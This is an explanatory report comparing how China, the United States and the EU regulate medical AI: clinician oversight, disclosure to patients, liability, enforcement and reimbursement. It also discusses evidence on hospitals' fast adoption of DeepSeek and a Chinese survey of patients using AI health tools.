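The AI Act has the most detailed provisions on checking. The provider must design a high-risk system so that users can understand its limits, override it and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. The hospital must assign oversight to competent people, follow the instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and suspend use if it finds a serious risk. These duties do not apply to medical devices until August 2028. Even then, they arguably will not apply to a model that the hospital built under the in-house exemption, because no notified body has to assess it.

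### What the patient must be told

A patient in China might never learn that a model drafted his diagnosis. According to Chambers, Chinese doctors have an explicit duty to disclose AI only in limited situations, such as AI-assisted invasive tests and robotic surgery, where the patient signs a consent form. For other uses, the hospital must follow the general rules on personal data and explain why and how it processes the patient's information. The TC260 draft would recommend much fuller disclosure. In online care, hospitals must explain the risks and obtain consent before treatment, but the 2022 rules do not require them to mention AI.

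In the United States, patients' right to be told that AI was used in their care depends on the state. Texas requires providers to tell them. California requires a disclaimer on clinical messages that generative AI writes to patients, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message. The California law does not cover a diagnosis that a doctor signs and explains in person.

The EU's AI Act requires deployers, such as hospitals, to tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them, but only for the uses listed in Annex III. That list includes emergency triage but not ordinary diagnostic devices. A hospital would therefore have to tell a patient if AI had decided how urgently he needed a doctor, but not if AI had drafted his diagnosis. National consent law may still require the hospital to disclose AI's role in the diagnosis.

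### Who pays for harm

An injured patient can blame the doctor who signed off, the hospital or the company that made the model. In China, a patient claiming malpractice must prove a wrongful act, damage, causation and fault, and fault is the hardest of these for patients to prove, according to Chambers. If a defective medical device caused the injury, the patient can also claim directly from the hospital, which then recovers the money from the developer. If the model is an ordinary product, the patient can claim from the developer and seller, but generally not from the hospital unless it caused the defect.

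If the model is kept outside device law, the patient therefore loses the simpler claim against the hospital as well as the NMPA's review. He may be even worse off if the hospital built the model for its own use. Chinese law defines a product mainly by whether it is for sale, so the model might not count as a product, and he would have only the malpractice claim.

Chinese courts rely on experts to decide whether an AI system is defective. The experts first check whether the design meets the relevant standards, and then whether an obvious improvement would have prevented the harm. Fangda's lawyers argue in the same guide that this approach works because the logic of diagnostic AI is always open to examination. That is doubtful for a language model, since even its developers often can't explain why it produced a particular answer. The lawyers know of no Chinese precedent on a fully opaque system.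 Contracts usually leave the hospital responsible for the final diagnosis, and a few insurers have tried offering cover for AI-related harm.

An injured American patient would normally sue the doctor and hospital for malpractice under state law. The patient can also bring a product liability claim against the developer, but courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product. Premarket approval, the FDA's strictest review route, blocks many state-law claims against the maker, while 510(k) clearance generally does not. A developer whose model was never a device also lacks this protection.

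The new EU Product Liability Directive favours patients more than the other laws do. It applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, and it expressly covers software, including AI. The developer pays for injury from a defective product even if it was not careless. A court can order the developer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is likely. The developer is also liable for defects introduced by its later updates. A hospital that substantially modifies a model can become liable as its manufacturer.

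The directive does not make every wrong diagnosis a defect. The developer could argue that no drafting tool is always right and that a competent doctor would have ordered a scan. The man would then need to bring a negligence claim under national law. The European Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal that would have made such claims easier in AI cases. If the hospital installed the model before 9 December, the 1985 directive applies, and it is much less clear whether that directive covers software.

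### Enforcement and payment in China

The known penalties over medical AI in China are for unregistered software and poor data security. In June 2023, for example, a Beijing company that developed software for analysing genetic data paid a fine for inadequate security, according to the Chambers guide. The guide mentions no penalty against a doctor for relying too much on AI.

The absence of such penalties and of publicly reported recalls specific to healthcare AI is weak evidence that nothing has gone wrong. Under the NHC's Order No. 13, in force since June 2025, health authorities must publish penalty decisions that have "a certain social impact", so minor cases can remain unpublished. A hospital may also record an error that began with a model as an ordinary misdiagnosis, particularly if nobody told the patient about the model. China has a central system for reporting adverse events with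 medical devices, but none for AI outside device law, such as the text-based language model.

On 8 October 2026 the NMPA's inspection centre sought comments on draft inspection points for AI medical devices, which may make inspections of manufacturers more specific. The draft concerns the regulation of products and would not cover a hospital's use of software that isn't a device.

China's payment rules give hospitals little direct reason to buy AI. In December 2025 the National Healthcare Security Administration classified AI-assisted diagnosis as an "extended item" within pathology, according to IANS's *Ethical issues on data compliance loom as China's healthcare leans on AI* (2026), which relays a report in the Greek City Times. In Chinese price lists, an extended item is another way of performing a service for the same price, so a hospital can bill for a pathology diagnosis made with AI's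 help but can't charge extra for the AI.

Fangda found in August 2026 that public insurance did not reimburse any AI healthcare product. The insurer may pay for the diagnosis, but the hospital must pay for the software from its own budget or recover the cost through the time the software saves. It saves the most time when doctors check the output quickly, which weakens the incentive for the careful review that the NHC expects of them.

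## What foreign analysts say about the Chinese model

Foreign analysts have written more about China's ambitions for medical AI than about the law that governs it. In *Fusion of AI and healthcare shows China is bullish*, the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), a German think tank, interprets the "AI + healthcare" opinions of October 2025 as a sign of official confidence in AI. It expects the plan to speed the rise of Chinese biopharmaceutical firms. But primary care is weak and underfunded, and MERICS thinks advanced treatment will stay out of reach for most Chinese people while the state puts "flashy high-tech projects" ahead of access to care. Its analyst Rebecca Arcesati says the party leadership "seems persuaded that AI will fix all of China's problems", but adds that it is too early to know the outcome.

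The State Council has since responded to part of this criticism. Its five-year health plan of July 2026 would limit the expansion of huge urban hospitals, according to Caixin's *China Unveils Sweeping Health Care Plan to Curb Mega-Hospitals and Boost AI* (2026). Those hospitals draw patients away from local clinics, so limiting their growth could help the clinics, but the clinics would still need money and doctors.

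Some of the best-known criticism published abroad comes from people who work in China. Researchers linked to Tsinghua University in Beijing wrote the 2025 article on DeepSeek in the American medical journal JAMA. Ruby Wang, whom foreign journalists often quote, was born in China, trained as a doctor in Britain and founded a health consultancy. She once advised Alibaba's health business, according to The Wire China's *Ruby Wang on How Tech is Driving China's Healthcare System* (2025), which is relevant when she praises Chinese platforms. Winnie Yip of Harvard and Yanzhong Huang of the Council on Foreign Relations comment on Chinese health policy from the United States.

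### Is China stricter than the United States on devices?

The argument that China is stricter comes mainly from academic reviews of approved products. Wang's 2025 review, which wrongly put all Chinese AI software in Class III, reports that 96% of the FDA's AI devices are in Class II. Seven products had clearance in both countries, and American approval usually came 8 to 14 months earlier. In August 2015, five years before it approved its first AI device, China's drug regulator also told makers of AI software for diagnosis or detection to submit clinical trial data, according to Zhang and colleagues' *A decade of review in global regulation and research*.

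However, a product's class does not show how much evidence its maker had to produce. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* found only three American approvals for AI that reads eye images. All three were Class II, yet the FDA had published details of pivotal trials, the main studies that support an approval.

The gap of 8 to 14 months is also hard to interpret. If a company files in China a year after it files in the United States, its Chinese approval will come a year later even if both regulators work at the same speed. The sample is also small, at seven products.

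*Technological innovation in healthcare* groups China with the United States as a country that speeds up the review of innovative devices, possibly with less evidence before sale. In McCarty (2025), *China a great AI med-tech market, but premarket review unpredictable*, the consultant Chang-Hong Whitney says the NMPA's review is still somewhat unpredictable, even though the agency has been unusually active in writing guidance on AI. Some of what companies experience as strictness may therefore be uncertainty, which delays them without protecting patients.

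China's apparently heavier use of clinical trials is better evidence of strictness, but that evidence doesn't cover text-based language models that the NMPA probably doesn't review.

### Have hospitals moved faster than the evidence?

In early 2025, Chinese hospitals rushed to install language models from DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that lets anyone download and run them. At least 300 hospitals were using the models for diagnosis or decision support by early March, according to *DeepSeek's AI in hospitals is 'too fast, too soon'* (2025), a South China Morning Post report reprinted in The Star. The Wire China cited one count of more than 755 hospitals and clinics by May. Even if all of these were hospitals, they would be about 2% of the 38,710 hospitals reported in *Data-Driven Healthy China Pathway* (Liu and Liu, 2026).

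The JAMA article appeared that April and asked whether this was "too fast, too soon". Its co-author Wong Tien Yin is a Singaporean eye doctor and the founding head of Tsinghua Medicine, so the warning came from inside Chinese medicine. According to the article, DeepSeek tends to generate "plausible but factually incorrect outputs". Doctors might accept these uncritically, and more cautious ones would have to verify the output while a patient waited. Many hospitals run the model on their own machines to protect patients' data, but they then have to secure the system themselves, and many lack the means. The article also raised concerns about people in poorly served areas who can get AI advice on their phones with no clinician to check it.

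A JAMA paper blamed hospitals' rush to install AI on pressure from "social media discourse", according to a Taipei Times (2025) column. Liu and Liu, who work at Sichuan University and at Vanderbilt University in the United States, describe a more lasting incentive. China's national appraisal of its tertiary (top-tier) public hospitals scores them on digital measures such as the quality of electronic records, and the results can affect a hospital's resources and its leaders' careers. The measures they list don't include the use of AI, but a director who gains from running a "smart hospital" has a reason to install it.

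Enthusiasts point to the time saved. *DeepSeek Deployed in 90 Chinese Tertiary Hospitals* (2025) cites a 40-fold gain in the efficiency of patient follow-up. The Wire China reports a similar claim from a hospital in Xuzhou, where automated calls to patients cut seven hours of staff work to 10 minutes. These figures don't show whether the calls catch complications that a nurse would have noticed. Still, a clumsy follow-up call is usually less dangerous than a wrong diagnosis, so a hospital could reasonably adopt AI faster for follow-up than for diagnosis.

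The evidence on diagnosis is thin. Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed studies of DeepSeek in medicine and found that it often performed about as well as proprietary models, but inconsistently across specialties. Most of the evidence was low-quality and came from simulations. The reliance on simulations matters because chatbots that match doctors in exams do worse in real conversations, according to studies mentioned in *China's overstretched healthcare looks to AI boom* (2026), an AFP report published in The Star.

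Yip has a similar concern about Chinese health AI in general. She told The Wire China that it is "unclear whether and how these products have been verified". Her concern is about missing evidence, so her remark does not show that the products fail.

Zhang Wenhong, a prominent infectious disease doctor at Fudan University in Shanghai, worries that if AI becomes the default, doctors without systematic training will lose the ability to judge its conclusions, according to an AFP report in The Star. If he is right, the main safeguard in the Chinese rules, a doctor who checks the output, would weaken as hospitals use AI more.

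### Can AI make up for weak clinics?

The strongest argument for the NHC's primary-care targets is that rural care can be very poor without AI. The Wire China cites a 2020 study in *The Lancet* in which as few as a fifth of village clinicians correctly diagnosed unstable angina, a common heart condition. In another study, Baidu's chatbot Ernie Bot correctly diagnosed asthma and unstable angina 77% of the time, compared with 25% for doctors in Luohe, a small city in Henan. Even a program that makes mistakes could help where care is this weak. Wong's own team found that primary-care doctors identified diabetic eye disease faster and more accurately with help from an AI model.

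Ruby Wang argues that technology offers China a faster and cheaper path while it is still building up primary care. Wong calls AI essential for China but a welcome extra in a country with a strong health system, such as Singapore.

But Ernie Bot also requested unnecessary tests and prescribed unsuitable drugs at high rates, as many Chinese doctors do. A clinic that followed its advice might recognise more heart disease but still treat it badly. The researchers suspected that the model had learned this from its training data.

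Huang says rural patients bypass local clinics for city hospitals, which attract more investment because they are busy, and the clinics fall further behind. Better software would not solve this problem. Yip adds that few newly trained doctors want to work in the countryside. She thinks that AI could raise standards where qualified staff are scarce, but that well-qualified doctors elsewhere may see it as a threat. In her view, the health system also has to reward doctors for using AI to improve care and hold them accountable for it.

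Analysts disagree about how far central planning can help. Liu and Liu report that officials had connected 503,000 primary-care institutions to regional health data platforms by December 2025, and they credit central coordination with aligning standards and investment. They also warn that frequent new demands burden small clinics and that institutions may meet targets only on paper, which they call "performative compliance". They would reward institutions for clinical benefit rather than for installing equipment.

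A specialist identified as Wu told China Daily that hospitals usually pilot AI at the top tier and then extend it through regional networks. AI therefore does not necessarily start where doctors are scarcest. The NHC's August 2026 count of counties suggests that software for general practitioners has since spread widely.

Dhunnoo (2026) writes in *The Healthcare AI Strategy Of China* that the strategy is meant to cut misdiagnosis in primary care from around 40–50% to about 15–20%. That aim would be a better test. Health officials could show whether AI had achieved it by publishing error rates from the same clinics before and after they adopted AI.

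China's medical AI sector may run out of money before anything else. Small hospitals and clinics face falling revenue and can't easily afford AI, while some developers give it free to famous hospitals to attract paying customers. Dhunnoo quotes an executive at Ant Group, whose health app has more than 100 million users, as saying the company had "no answer" on a business model.

### A survey of Chinese users

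Patients also have to be able to use the technology. For *Artificial intelligence-enabled healthcare access and user experience* (2026), Tang, Li and Qi Wang surveyed Chinese adults about AI or "intelligent" medical functions such as symptom checkers, hospital triage and tools that explain test reports. Tang and Wang work at Chinese universities, and Li works at University College London.

The researchers distributed an online questionnaire through the messaging app WeChat on 22 and 23 May 2026. Of 480 respondents, 430 passed an attention check, and 398 of those had used at least one of six functions in the previous six months. The team divided the 430 into three groups by how well the respondents thought they could find, operate and judge such tools.

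| Self-rated digital capability | Respondents | Cut back or gave up because of barriers |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | 159 | 79 (50%) |
| Middle | 146 | 40 (27%) |
| Higher | 125 | 29 (23%) |

The barriers included trouble finding or using a function, awkward procedures and worries about privacy. In the lower group, 46% also reported difficulty using the tools on their own, compared with 18% in the higher group. This fits Ruby Wang's warning in *When the Algorithm Starts Seeing the Patient First* (2026) that older and rural patients may come to depend on relatives or staff to use a digital system.

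People who used the functions more often also found it easier to get advice and understand reports. This link was stronger among less digitally capable people, the opposite of what Tang and colleagues expected. Capable users may have already found the process easy and had less room to improve, or the less capable people who managed to use AI may have had unusual help or motivation. The survey can't separate these explanations. It also can't show that using AI made anything easier, because the researchers questioned each person only once.

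These figures probably understate the real barriers. About three-quarters of respondents had at least a junior-college education, and people who struggle to open an online questionnaire could not take part. The researchers also relied on respondents to recognise AI and did not check the software behind each function.

The survey measured access and experience, not patient safety. An app's ease of use does not show whether it gives sound advice or would miss a heart attack. Tang and colleagues had no equivalent American or European survey, so their results cannot show whether Chinese patients find medical AI easier or harder to use than patients elsewhere do.

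### Do scattered rules leave gaps between regulators?

Wong told The Wire China that nobody has clearly defined the whole process of training, evaluating, testing and monitoring an AI model in health care. Peiling Yap, chief scientist at the Geneva nonprofit HealthAI, says that AI tools built by hospitals often fall outside device rules (Wei, 2026, *Will robots cut need for surgeons?*, in the state newspaper China Daily). Yap was discussing oversight worldwide, but the comment is especially relevant to China because more hospitals there were developing their own language models, according to an October 2026 report in China Daily.

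Ruby Wang describes how a doctor can be responsible for decisions that others shaped. An online platform may summarise a patient's history and rank the urgency of the case before the doctor sees it. The developer designed the model, and the hospital decided where it fits into the working day. The doctor still answers for the final decision, and needs enough time, information and authority to challenge the earlier steps. Dhunnoo worries that liability is legally unclear when an AI system and a clinician disagree.

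Several regulators can arguably cover more than a single regulator could, provided they coordinate. The American and European systems also spread responsibility across several laws and bodies. In the legal half of their study, Tang and colleagues compared selected texts from China, the United States and the EU on six functions: product entry, the use of AI within health services, data governance, transparency, accountability and monitoring over a product's life. They found overlapping rules in all three, and advise comparing them function by function instead of treating them as three distinct national models.

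They do identify one gap for patients. The Chinese texts they compared require hospitals to disclose the risks of online care and manufacturers to state their devices' limitations, but do not give patients a general right to an explanation of AI decisions.

Tang and colleagues' choice of texts limits their comparison. For China, they used the NMPA's 2022 device guidance and the NHC's 2018 rules on online care. They left out Order No. 8 and the 2022 rules on online diagnosis, which contain the NHC's most direct provisions on AI. For the EU, they used the AI Act as adopted in 2024, before the Digital Omnibus postponed its high-risk duties. Readers could therefore underestimate how much the NHC has said about AI and overestimate how many hospitals the EU's rules already bind.

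Few foreign analysts discuss the division of responsibility between the NMPA and the NHC. Chambers' *Healthcare AI 2025*, a guide for lawyers, describes the arrangement without judging how well it works. MERICS does not mention it, and Ruby Wang's essay is about doctors, hospitals and platforms. None of the three cites a case in which the division let a dangerous product through, or one in which the two regulators caught such a product by cooperating.
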